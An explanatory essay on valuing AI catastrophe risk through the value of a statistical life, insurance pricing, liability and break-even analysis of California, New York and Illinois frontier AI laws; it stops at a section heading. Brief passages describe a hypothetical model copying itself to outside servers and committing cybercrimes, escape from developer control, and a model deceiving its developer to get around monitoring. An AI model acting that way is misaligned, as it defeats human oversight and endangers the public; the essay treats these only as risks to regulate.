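# Using the value of a statistical life and catastrophe insurance to regulate frontier AI

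## How regulators value lives and insurers price disasters

Government agencies and insurers both estimate the dollar cost of accidents that may never happen. An agency weighing a safety rule estimates how many deaths the rule would prevent, converts that number into dollars using the value of a statistical life (VSL), and compares the total with the cost of the rule. An insurer deciding whether to cover an airline or a power plant estimates how often accidents will happen and how much they will cost, and bases its yearly premium on those estimates.

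Economists and lawyers have proposed using both methods on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The disasters they consider include AI help with biological or chemical weapons and models that escape their developers' control. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Both methods were developed for hazards with long records of deaths and claims, such as road accidents and factory injuries, and no such record exists for AI disasters of this size.

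### The value of a statistical life

If 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying in the coming year, on average one of them will die. If each would pay $1,200 to remove the risk, the group would pay $12 million to avoid that one expected death, and $12 million is their value of a statistical life (VSL). Dividing one person's payment by the size of the risk gives the same answer: $1,200 ÷ (1/10,000) = $12 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives a similar example on its *Mortality Risk Valuation* page, in which 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk, for a VSL of $10 million.

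Agencies value the deaths a rule is expected to prevent by multiplying their number by the value of a statistical life. A rule that cuts the yearly risk of death by one in a million for each of 300 million people prevents 300 expected deaths a year. At $12 million per death prevented, that benefit is worth $3.6 billion a year. The rule passes a cost-benefit test if it costs $2 billion a year, but at $5 billion it would need other benefits to pass.

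Most estimates of the VSL come from wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safe ones, and economists use the difference to infer how much workers require to accept the extra risk. In an example from the economist James Broughel's *Rethinking the Value of Life*, a worker who wants at least $100 to accept an added 1-in-100,000 chance of death has an implicit VSL of $10 million. Dangerous jobs also differ from safe ones in many other ways, which makes it hard to isolate the pay for risk. In *Using data from the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries*, W. Kip Viscusi therefore looks for the extra pay associated with risk after controlling for other characteristics of the job and the worker. Other researchers instead survey people about how much they would pay for slightly more safety.

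Estimates of the value of a statistical life vary widely. For its current figure, EPA (2024) pools 26 estimates from studies published between 1974 and 1991, 21 based on wages and five on surveys. They range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million in 2022 dollars. Using labor-market data, Kniesner and Leeth estimated $1.34 million for the United States, $7.39 million for Australia and $17.02 million for Japan. EPA fitted a statistical distribution to the 26 estimates and took its mean, $10.7 million. The agency concedes that the wage studies may contain considerable measurement error and may reflect outdated attitudes to risk.

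Two other departments use higher figures. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) a central value of $14.1 million for changes in risk in 2026, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million. HHS started from a research review with a midpoint of $9.0 million in 2013 and raised it for inflation and growth in real earnings. The Department of Transportation (DOT) made similar adjustments to its 2012 figure of $9.1 million. Since March 20, 2026, DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) has put the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars. Part of the gap with EPA exists because the figures are for different years; DOT's figure for 2022 was $12.5 million. HHS's range, in which the high estimate is more than three times the low one,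 is a better guide to how uncertain the number is. Even a factor of three is small compared with the disagreement over how likely an AI disaster is. EPA still publishes its VSL, although early in 2026 it stopped putting money values on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles, as *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes.

Agencies sometimes need to value a year of life rather than a whole life. HHS divides its VSL by the remaining life expectancy of a 40-year-old, which is 23.1 years when later years are discounted at 3% a year. This gives $611,000 per year of life. Viscusi's newest labor-market estimates run from $600,000 to $800,000 at the same rate, according to an abstract posted in *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (Solum 2026). EPA recommends against the method, saying it rests on large assumptions that some studies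 contradict. The choice between valuing lives and valuing life-years matters most for hazards that mainly kill the old or the sick. If a disaster killed Americans of every age, the victims' average age would be close to the 40 that HHS assumes, so the two methods would give similar totals.

EPA states that the VSL is not an estimate of what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal rulemaking, says in its 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, that the VSL also does not apply to very large reductions in an individual's risk. OMB replaced that circular in 2023 but reinstated it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

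OMB's second limit matters a good deal for AI because some of the AI risks under debate are large. Someone who would pay $1,200 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk would, at the same rate, have to pay $1.2 million to remove a 1-in-10 risk. Most people do not have $1.2 million, so the amount they would pay cannot keep rising in proportion to the risk.

Broughel thinks the official caveats that the VSL values risks and not people are semantics, because an agency that expects a rule to save two lives still multiplies the VSL by two. He also points out that the public will pay far more to rescue a known child from a well than to save an unknown one, and asks why the same life should have two values. He is right about the multiplication, but the caveats also concern how the VSL was estimated, which was mostly from the pay workers accepted for taking small risks.

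EPA warns that applying a VSL from one kind of risk to another may introduce bias. It lists eight features that affect how people perceive a danger, including whether it is voluntary, catastrophic, new or controllable. Unlike a roofer, who chooses a familiar danger and has some control over it, a bystander to an AI disaster would face an unfamiliar danger without choice or control. EPA still applies the same figure to every risk because it finds no consensus on the direction or size of the correction, although one might expect people to pay more to avoid a death like the bystander's. The VSL also varies between countries. Broughel cites a 2017 study by Viscusi and Masterman that put the average at about $100,000 in Ethiopia and more than $16 million in Norway, largely because of differences in wealth. For a disaster that crossed borders, the total would depend heavily on which country's figure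 the analyst used.

### What an insurance premium contains

An insurer builds its price from three items:

premium = expected loss + expenses + charge for capital

The expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Expenses cover sales, claims handling and staff. The charge for capital pays investors for keeping money available for years when claims exceed premiums.

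For rare disasters, the charge for capital can be much larger than the rest of the premium. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 fire policies, each of which pays $1 million if a building burns down, and each building has a 1% chance of burning in a given year. The insurer should expect ten fires a year and $10 million in claims. If the fires are independent, the total will rarely be far from that, and a year with more than 25 fires should come less than once in 10,000 years. About $15 million of capital, on top of the $10 million for expected claims, is then enough. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that capital at risk, the charge is $750,000. With $2 million of expenses, the premiums come to $12.75 million.

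Now imagine an insurer with a single policy that pays $1 billion, again with a 1% chance each year. The expected loss is still $10 million, but the insurer needs nearly the whole billion on hand to pay a claim, which costs about $50 million a year at 5%. The premium comes to about $62 million, more than six times the expected loss.

Real insurers avoid much of this cost by holding many unrelated risks and passing some of them to reinsurers, which insure insurers. The same capital can then back many policies, because few will require payment at the same time. Investors in a catastrophe bond instead hand over the full amount in advance and lose some or all of it if a defined disaster occurs. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI, attributes the high price of catastrophe bond cover to this full upfront funding.

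### Which risks insurers can carry

Insurance scholars have long used lists of conditions that make a risk insurable, many of them based on Berliner's 1982 list. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, condense Berliner's list to six criteria and apply them to AI. Everyday failures such as a chatbot's false statements or a slow decline in a model's accuracy meet all six. A model's failure is harder to insure when many businesses depend on that one developer's model.

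Insurers need data on past claims to estimate the probability and cost of losses. If the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss is somewhere between 0.5% and 3%, the expected yearly loss is between $5 million and $30 million. Leung and colleagues found no published claims history for any of the AI insurance products they examined, and two of the specialist sellers, Armilla and AIUC, had been writing such policies for less than two years. A companion study assembled 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026, but incident counts don't measure how often customers claim or how much each claim costs, and there have been no AI catastrophes to count.

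To be insurable, losses must also not all happen at once. A hurricane strikes one region, so an insurer with customers on several continents can pay for the damage with premiums collected elsewhere. This does not work for pandemics, which reach much of the world at once, and *Covid-19*, an article on how insurers manage risk, notes that cyber risk has the same problem because computers are connected. Frontier AI has it too, since a flaw in a widely used model would affect every business that relies on it, all on the same day. Leung and colleagues judge that independence between losses fails here "by construction", and that a premium large enough to cover the combined loss would be more than any customer would pay.

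The insurer must also be able to survive the worst case. Trout puts the limit of commercial cover for a single company at about $20 billion, and the combined surplus of US property and casualty insurers, the money they hold beyond what they expect to pay out, at about $1.1 trillion. At $12 million a death, $20 billion corresponds to fewer than 1,700 deaths and the entire surplus to about 92,000. Insurers can protect themselves by capping what a policy pays, but the developer, the victims or the government then bear any loss above the cap. Some insurers now exclude generative AI from their general liability policies altogether.

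The last condition is limited moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Leung and colleagues see little of it among businesses that use an AI model, since they have no control over how the developer builds it. The developer, however, controls how long to test a model and when to release it, and full insurance would weaken its reasons to be careful. Trout lists several ways insurers can counter this. They can leave the policyholder with part of each loss, base the premium on the policyholder's own record, monitor its conduct, or refuse cover to a company that ignores agreed practices. All of these require the insurer to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Trout, who works for AIUC, is more optimistic than many insurance scholars that insurers can do this, but he too concludes that the market will not produce the right kind of insurer for AI catastrophes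 without government intervention.

### Liability, and companies that cannot pay

Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to others, so an insurer's payouts depend on when the law holds the policyholder liable. Under negligence, a company owes damages only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it owes damages for the harm it caused even if it was careful. Strict liability already applies to nuclear power and to activities the law calls ultrahazardous. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* favors it for certain AI catastrophes, partly because insurers could then concentrate on whether a system is dangerous and worry less about what a court will consider careless.

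Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that would do $1 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $3 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution is worth taking because it reduces expected harm by $5 million a year, from $10 million to $5 million. Under negligence, a court that compared those figures would find the company careless if it skipped the precaution, so the company takes it and owes nothing if the accident happens anyway. Under strict liability, the company also takes the precaution, because it saves $5 million a year in expected damages. But it still bears the remaining $5 million, which gives it a reason to look for safer methods or do less of the dangerous activity.

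If the same company has only $200 million in assets, it is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages a court would award and so is not fully deterred by them. Bankruptcy caps its loss at $200 million. Under strict liability, the precaution now saves the company 0.5% of $200 million, or $1 million a year, but costs $3 million, so the company skips it. The company also skips it under negligence, because carelessness exposes it to an expected loss of only $2 million.

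With $400 million in assets, the company still has a financial reason to take care under negligence, because spending $3 million on care lets it escape an expected loss of $4 million. Under strict liability, the same spending saves only $2 million, so the company loses money by taking care. The case for strict liability therefore depends more than the case for negligence on companies having the money, or the insurance, to pay.

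Compulsory insurance can restore the company's incentive to take the precaution. If the law required $1 billion of cover and the insurer could verify the precaution, taking it would lower the premium by about $5 million, more than its $3 million cost. The law has to require the cover because, as Trout explains, a judgment-proof company gains nothing by insuring debts it would never pay. He reports strong evidence of this problem in studies of environmental damage, and cites Boomhower's 2019 work on drilling as finding that mandatory insurance can improve outcomes.

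Whether frontier developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. Using figures from mid-2025, Trout argues that a $20 billion judgment would not bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta, which each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, but could well bankrupt younger companies. A disaster that killed 100,000 people would, at $12 million a death, cause $1.2 trillion in harm, more than the net assets of any of the four.

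A regulator and an insurer can therefore put very different values on the same danger. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a developer's model will cause an accident that kills 1,000 people. A regulator using a VSL of $12 million counts every death, whoever the victims are and whether or not anyone can sue, and puts the expected harm at $120 million a year. An insurer counts only what its policyholder will owe or lose. If it has sold the developer $500 million of liability cover, its expected loss is at most $5 million a year, and less if the developer has a good chance of winning in court. A low premium on that policy would suggest that the developer's legal exposure is low, but it would be very weak evidence that the public is safe.

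## A cost-benefit test of state frontier AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. If a federal agency wanted to impose the same duties, and they were costly enough, it would first have to compare their cost with the deaths and damage they might prevent. The federal orders that require this comparison do not bind state legislatures, but the three laws are specific enough for an outsider to attempt it.

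### What the laws require

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, describes the changes. Illinois enacted SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

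All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They place the heavier duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces from the California statute. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct:

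- expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, with no meaningful human oversight
- escape from the control of the developer or user

The same thresholds appear in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage in California or New York.

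A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it protects unreleased models from theft, and it must then follow that framework. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months or so it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from its own internal use of its models. It must also report critical safety incidents, which include a loss of control that injures someone and, in some circumstances, a model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring. If an incident puts people in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to alert the authorities in all three states. Other provisions differ:

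| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for other incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower protections specific to frontier AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

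New York's original act prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required annual audits, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments removed the prohibition and the audits and cut the penalties by 90%. Illinois then required audits of whether developers have met their obligations under the framework section of its law. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. No state sets a maximum level of risk that a model may pose.

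### What officials have estimated

The California Department of Justice expected SB 53 to cost it about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill's July 2025 draft. Planning a public computing cluster, which has little to do with preventing catastrophes, would cost another $2.5 million. The committee could not say what enforcing the whistleblower rules would cost.

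*SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature's analysis of the September draft, repeats these figures. By then legislators had moved incident reporting from the Attorney General's Department of Justice to the Office of Emergency Services, so part of the estimate covered work the department would no longer do. Neither analysis estimates what developers would spend or puts a dollar value on the disasters the law might prevent. New York and Illinois avoid much of the cost to taxpayers by charging large developers for the regulator's expenses.

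Both sides in the California debate made claims about developers' costs but gave no figures. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, wrote that the bill required an impractical amount of planning for speculative misuse and would slow the release of beneficial AI. It also objected to a $100 million computing-cost threshold that is not in the enacted law, and its concern for startups is weaker now that the heavier duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. Supporters led by the Secure AI Project called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing." If they are right, the law costs developers little but also has little effect on their behavior.

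In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a comparable rule that would require companies to notify it every quarter about training runs and computing clusters above certain sizes. The rule was not final when AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) summarized it from a copy made that November. Complying with such a rule mainly takes staff time, and an agency can estimate the cost from hours and wages. The benefit depends on what officials do with the reports and is much harder to price.

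The best-known figure for the European Union's AI Act is an added cost of 17%, from a study of compliance costs. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, reported that figure as an overhead on all AI spending and put the total at more than €30 billion by 2025. The researchers who did the study objected in a reply published by CEPS (2021), a Brussels research institute. They wrote that the main costs apply only to high-risk systems and that the think tank had used an upper bound that ignored what companies would have done anyway. Even the corrected figure covers only compliance costs and does not count any harm avoided.

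### How a federal agency would run the test

President Reagan's Executive Order 12,291 of 1981 required a regulatory impact analysis for every rule with an effect on the economy of $100 million or more a year. President Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Order 12,866, which kept the requirement and is still in force. According to Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the White House can hold up a rule if the agency skips this analysis, but courts will not strike the rule down for that reason.

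Under OMB's guidance, Circular A-4, an agency begins by explaining why a rule is necessary and describing the baseline, or what would happen without the rule. It compares the rule with alternatives and estimates the effects of each in physical terms, such as deaths avoided. It converts what it can into dollars, discounts future amounts, and checks how much the result depends on uncertain assumptions. It describes in words the effects it cannot express in dollars.

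The baseline for the state AI laws is hard to set. According to the findings in California's SB 53, the major developers had voluntarily adopted frameworks before the law required them, although not all reported consistently. A cost-benefit test should therefore count only the benefits and costs that the law adds. California's law will have been in force for a year when the Illinois law takes effect, so the Illinois law mostly adds the audit.

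Estimating deaths avoided is a larger obstacle. The agency needs the yearly probability of a disaster with and without the law, but expert estimates of the risk vary widely because there are no past catastrophes to base them on.

The federal government has also withdrawn its 2023 revision of Circular A-4, which had lowered the rate for discounting future benefits and counted the global effects of climate change, according to the policy scholar Stuart Shapiro in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*. The restored 2003 version uses rates of 3% and 7% instead of 2%. The rate matters for any safety rule whose costs come long before its benefits. At 2%, preventing $1 billion of harm ten years from now is worth $820 million today, and at 7% it is worth $508 million.

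Shapiro also describes an October 2025 memo from the White House office that reviews regulations. The memo cuts the review period for deregulatory actions from 90 days to 28. It also lists benefits of deregulation that agencies do not have to quantify, such as greater private freedom. An agency repealing an AI safety rule could therefore cite gains in freedom without measuring them.

In a rule on gas turbines dated January 15, 2026, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It said such values had given the public a false sense of precision. It would still estimate how many tons of pollution a rule removes while it considered other ways to describe the uncertainty. This was EPA's position as of February, when the law firm Arnold & Porter wrote about the change. According to the firm, the change did not alter the legal basis of the turbine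 standards, because the Clean Air Act does not require EPA to weigh industry's costs against the dollar value of better health.

Caroline Cecot, a law professor and former president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis, replies in The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat*. She quotes the economist Alan Krupnick, who said that "costs are uncertain, too", and notes that EPA cited no new science and no flaw in the existing studies. She argues that leaving out the dollar value of a large benefit makes a rule look worse than it is, because the costs are still in dollars. She has the stronger case on air pollution, where a large body of research links exposure to deaths. EPA's complaint would be hard to answer if it were made about a precise estimate of the lives an AI law will save. But the California analyses have the fault that Cecot describes, because they list the state's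 costs in dollars and leave the benefits blank.

### Break-even analysis and its precedents

Break-even analysis gets around the missing probability by reversing the calculation. The analyst does not estimate how much a rule will reduce the chance of a disaster. Instead, the analyst works out how much it would have to reduce that chance for the benefits to equal the costs:

required cut in yearly probability = yearly cost of the rule ÷ loss if the disaster happens

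The Department of Homeland Security has used this method for rules against terrorist attacks. Its analysts can estimate the cost of a screening program and the harm a particular attack would do, but they have much less basis for estimating how often terrorists will attempt one, partly because terrorists change their plans in response to security. So the department describes an attack, assigns the deaths a dollar value using a VSL, adds the property damage, and calculates how often the rule would have to prevent such an attack to be worth its cost.

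In a hypothetical example, a screening rule costs $200 million a year and guards against an attack that would kill 200 people and destroy $1.6 billion of property. If each death is valued at $12 million, the total loss is $4 billion. The rule breaks even if it prevents one such attack every 20 years or, equivalently, cuts the yearly probability of an attack by five percentage points. Officials then have to judge whether a reduction that large is plausible, perhaps using intelligence reports.

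The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has more evidence for a cost-benefit test. It puts a dollar value on each person-rem, a unit for the combined radiation dose of everyone exposed. In 1995 it multiplied a VSL of $3 million by a health risk of about 7 in 10,000 per person-rem and rounded the result to $2,000. It later raised the value to $5,200, using a higher VSL. At that value, the health benefits of a $1 million reactor improvement cover its cost if it prevents about 190 person-rem of exposure. Engineers can forecast whether it will prevent that much, using models of how often pumps and valves fail and how far radiation would spread.

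Frontier AI is closer to the terrorism case. Help with weapons, the first kind of conduct in the state laws, depends on what a malicious person decides to do, and that person may switch to another model if one developer's safeguards are good. AI danger also has no unit like the person-rem. A developer can measure how often a model answers forbidden questions in a test, but there is no agreed way to convert the result into expected deaths.

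### The test applied to a state law

Suppose a state law costs $100 million a year, counting developers' staff time, auditors' fees and the regulator's budget. This figure is assumed because no official estimate of the full cost exists. It is 50 times what California's Department of Justice expected to spend each year, and it happens to equal the threshold at which Reagan's order required a full analysis.

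Suppose the law guards against a disaster that would kill 10,000 people and do $60 billion of damage. At a VSL of $12 million, the deaths count for $120 billion, so the total loss is $180 billion. If the law costs $100 million a year, it breaks even by cutting the yearly probability of the disaster by about 0.056 percentage points ($100 million divided by $180 billion), or preventing one such disaster every 1,800 years on average.

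The result is very different for a disaster right at the statutory thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage. The deaths count for $600 million, so the total loss is $1.6 billion. To pass the test, the law must cut the yearly probability of such a disaster by 6.25 percentage points, which is equivalent to preventing one every 16 years on average.

A law cannot remove more risk than exists, so whether it could achieve either cut depends on how likely the disaster would be without it. The table adds a disaster of intermediate size and shows what share of the risk the law would have to eliminate at two starting probabilities.

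| Disaster | Total loss | Required cut in yearly probability | Share of risk to remove if the yearly chance is 1% | Share if the yearly chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 deaths, $60 billion damage | $180 billion | 0.056 points | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 deaths, $10 billion damage | $22 billion | 0.45 points | 45% | 4.5% |
| 50 deaths, $1 billion damage | $1.6 billion | 6.25 points | Impossible | 62.5% |

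If the largest of these disasters is estimated to have a 1% chance of happening each year, the law needs to prevent only about one in 18 of them to be worth $100 million a year. If the estimate is one in 10,000, even preventing all of them would not by itself make the law worth that much.

The choice of VSL matters much less. The required cut for the largest disaster rises from 0.056 to 0.079 points with HHS's low value of $6.6 million and falls to 0.036 with its high value of $21.5 million.

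A single law can also reduce several risks, and the benefits add up. Cutting the chance of the threshold disaster by one percentage point would be worth $16 million a year. The law would then need to cut the chance of the largest disaster by only 0.047 percentage points to cover the remaining $84 million. A full analysis would include smaller incidents too, since a framework that keeps thieves from stealing a model probably prevents some ordinary cybercrime.

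### The value per life in the thresholds

The laws treat an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. If legislators meant those two harms to be equally serious, they were valuing each casualty at $20 million. That is higher than the central figures of EPA, HHS and DOT but within HHS's range. At $12 million a death, $1 billion is equivalent to about 83 deaths.

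Earlier drafts implied a lower value per life. New York's original act set the thresholds at 100 people and $1 billion, or $10 million a person, and a California Assembly committee analysis of a draft of SB 53 gives nearly the same pair. Legislators then halved the number of people and kept the dollar threshold, which doubled the implied value to $20 million. They were probably choosing round numbers rather than changing their minds about what a life is worth, so the $20 million is best treated as a rough check that the two thresholds are of similar size.

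Agencies value most injuries at a fraction of a death, but the statutes count a serious injury the same as a death. An incident that seriously injured 51 people, killed nobody and damaged nothing would qualify as a catastrophe. The harm could be valued at far less than the $1.6 billion in the worked example, so it would be even harder for a law aimed only at such incidents to break even.

The thresholds, however, define which risks developers should assess and report, not whether a law's benefits exceed its costs. A legislature can sensibly set them low so that it hears about dangers early, even though most of the expected benefit may come from disasters many times larger.

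### What the test leaves out

Legislators can use a break-even figure to see how effective a law must be to justify its costs, but they need other evidence to judge whether it is that effective. There are reasons to doubt that the three state laws have a large effect. SB 53 does not prescribe particular standards for developers' safety plans, according to the California Legislature's analysis. In California, a developer that skipped a $20 million test it had promised in its framework would face a penalty of at most $1 million for that violation. By comparison, raising the yearly chance of the 10,000-death disaster by 0.056 percentage points does $100 million of expected harm. The developer would also risk lawsuits and bad publicity, which might deter it more than the penalty would.

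But the laws also produce information that the simple calculation ignores. Incident reports and risk summaries could show regulators that a danger is greater than they thought, in time to adopt a stronger rule, or that it is smaller, so they could drop some requirements. California's first annual summary of incidents is due from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. These reports will cover near misses as well as harm, and over several years they may give analysts a better starting point for estimating the probabilities. They will not settle how likely a catastrophe is, because a safety incident at a developer is far less serious than an event that kills 10,000 people.

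An analyst can also sway the result by choosing the size of the disaster. If the analyst assumes 10 million deaths, the loss at $12 million each is $120 trillion. A $100 million law would then need to cut the yearly probability by less than one in a million to break even, so almost any rule would pass. A VSL estimated from small risks was not meant for an event that would kill about 3% of Americans, and the problem is worse if losses have no finite average, the case Weitzman's theorem addresses. An honest analyst would show several sizes of disaster, as the table does, and say which of them the law could realistically affect.

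It would also have to specify whose losses count. About one American in nine lives in California. If the 10,000 deaths and $60 billion of damage were spread evenly over the country, Californians would bear about $20 billion of the combined loss. If a state official counted only residents' losses but the law's full $100 million cost, the required cut would rise from 0.056 to 0.5 points. The benefits of safer models go mostly to people outside the state that regulates them, which is an argument for federal rules or for states adopting similar ones, as these three have.

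Finally, the $100 million does not include the cost of delay. Suppose each new generation of models is worth $50 billion a year to its users, and the law delays its release by a week. Users lose about $960 million, the total cost for that year rises to nearly $1.1 billion, and the required cut for the largest disaster rises more than tenfold, to 0.59 points. A one-day delay would raise it to 0.13 points. If a late model also delayed a medical treatment, the analyst would have to count any resulting deaths at $12 million each, the same as deaths from a disaster.

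The current laws should cause little delay of this kind, because a developer may publish its report on the day it releases the model and no official has to approve the release. New York's original ban on deploying unreasonably risky models could have caused much longer delays, but it might also have prevented more harm. The same is true of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. For laws like those, lost time could easily be the largest cost, and leaving it out would make the test far too easy to pass.

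Newsom objected that SB 1047 lacked an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. Break-even analysis can narrow the argument to one requirement at a time, though it cannot supply the analysis he wanted. If yearly audits in Illinois cost all large developers together $20 million, the audits would have to cut the annual chance of the 10,000-death disaster by about 0.011 percentage points to break even, which is equivalent to preventing one such disaster every 9,000 years. Legislators could reasonably disagree about whether to accept that cost, depending on whether they expect auditors to catch serious lapses or to check paperwork and miss the dangerous models. Only experience with the audits, which begin in 2028, is likely to change many minds.

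## Jones's estimate of what to spend on AI risk

Break-even analysis tests one law at a time. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much a whole country should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans cut back so much on ordinary activity that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. Jones argues only that people will make large sacrifices to avoid a risk of that size, not that 4% was the right amount to give up.

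He then applies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP. People would pay at most that much to remove the whole risk. Jones built a model to work out how much they should spend, which depends on how much of the risk the money removes.

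### The choice in the model

A typical person has income y and divides it between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. At the end of the first period, AI either kills everyone or does not. The probability of extinction, δ(x), falls as safety spending rises. Anyone who survives enjoys the rest of life, which has value V, and the discount factor β reduces that value because it comes later. The person chooses x to maximize

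u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the utility, or satisfaction, from consuming now. One more dollar of safety spending costs the person the utility of a dollar of consumption, u′(c). In return, extinction risk falls by −δ′(x), and that reduction is worth −δ′(x) × βV. At the best level of spending, the cost and the gain are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

To turn this into a share of income, multiply both sides by x and divide both by u′(c) × c. The left side becomes x/c. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, x/c is the same as s/(1 − s). On the right, Jones defines the effectiveness of spending, η, as the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%. This gives

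s/(1 − s) = η × δ(x) × βV/(u′(c) × c)

In words, the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal effectiveness × risk × value of life, where the value of life is measured in multiples of a person's consumption.

Jones first fills in the formula with numbers he considers low. He assumes a 1% risk over the next two decades and sets effectiveness at 0.01, so raising safety spending by 1% would cut the risk to 0.9999%. The value of life is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000, or about 180. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, which makes s slightly less than 1.8% of GDP.

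### The full model and its results

The short calculation treats effectiveness as fixed, although the first billion dollars probably does more good than the hundredth billion. In the full model, some of the risk cannot be removed, and each additional dollar removes less of the rest. Jones picks a baseline value for each unknown, then runs 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from a range.

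| Parameter | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no safety spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of that risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one full year of GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

In Jones's baseline case, spending an entire year's GDP on safety would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. People discount the future by 1% a year, and a dollar matters four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. Jones gives no weight to future generations in this case. The danger arrives in ten years, when a 40-year-old who now has 40 years left will have only 30. The lost years and discounting together reduce the value of life from 180 to about 120 years of consumption.

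With these values, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best amount falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. Giving some weight to one future generation, as large as today's population, raises the best amount to 29.5%. Across the simulations, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP, and it is at least 1% in 65.1% of them and zero in 33.1%.

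These figures come from the March 2025 draft. Jones repeated the simulation results in slides that August, and in the chapter published later that year he again concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year makes sense in most scenarios. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts that at more than $310 billion a year for the United States.

Zero is the best amount when even the first dollar of safety spending costs more than it gains. Jones approximates this condition as

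share of removable risk that a year of GDP removes × years of spending × willingness to pay < 1

Willingness to pay, measured in years of GDP, is what people would give up to remove all of the removable risk. At baseline it is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3 and spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk were 0.1%, the left side would be 0.3 and the country should spend nothing. It should also spend nothing if money were only a fifth as effective. The simulations in which optimal spending is zero are those where the risk is very small or money can do very little to reduce it.

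### An error in the draft's units

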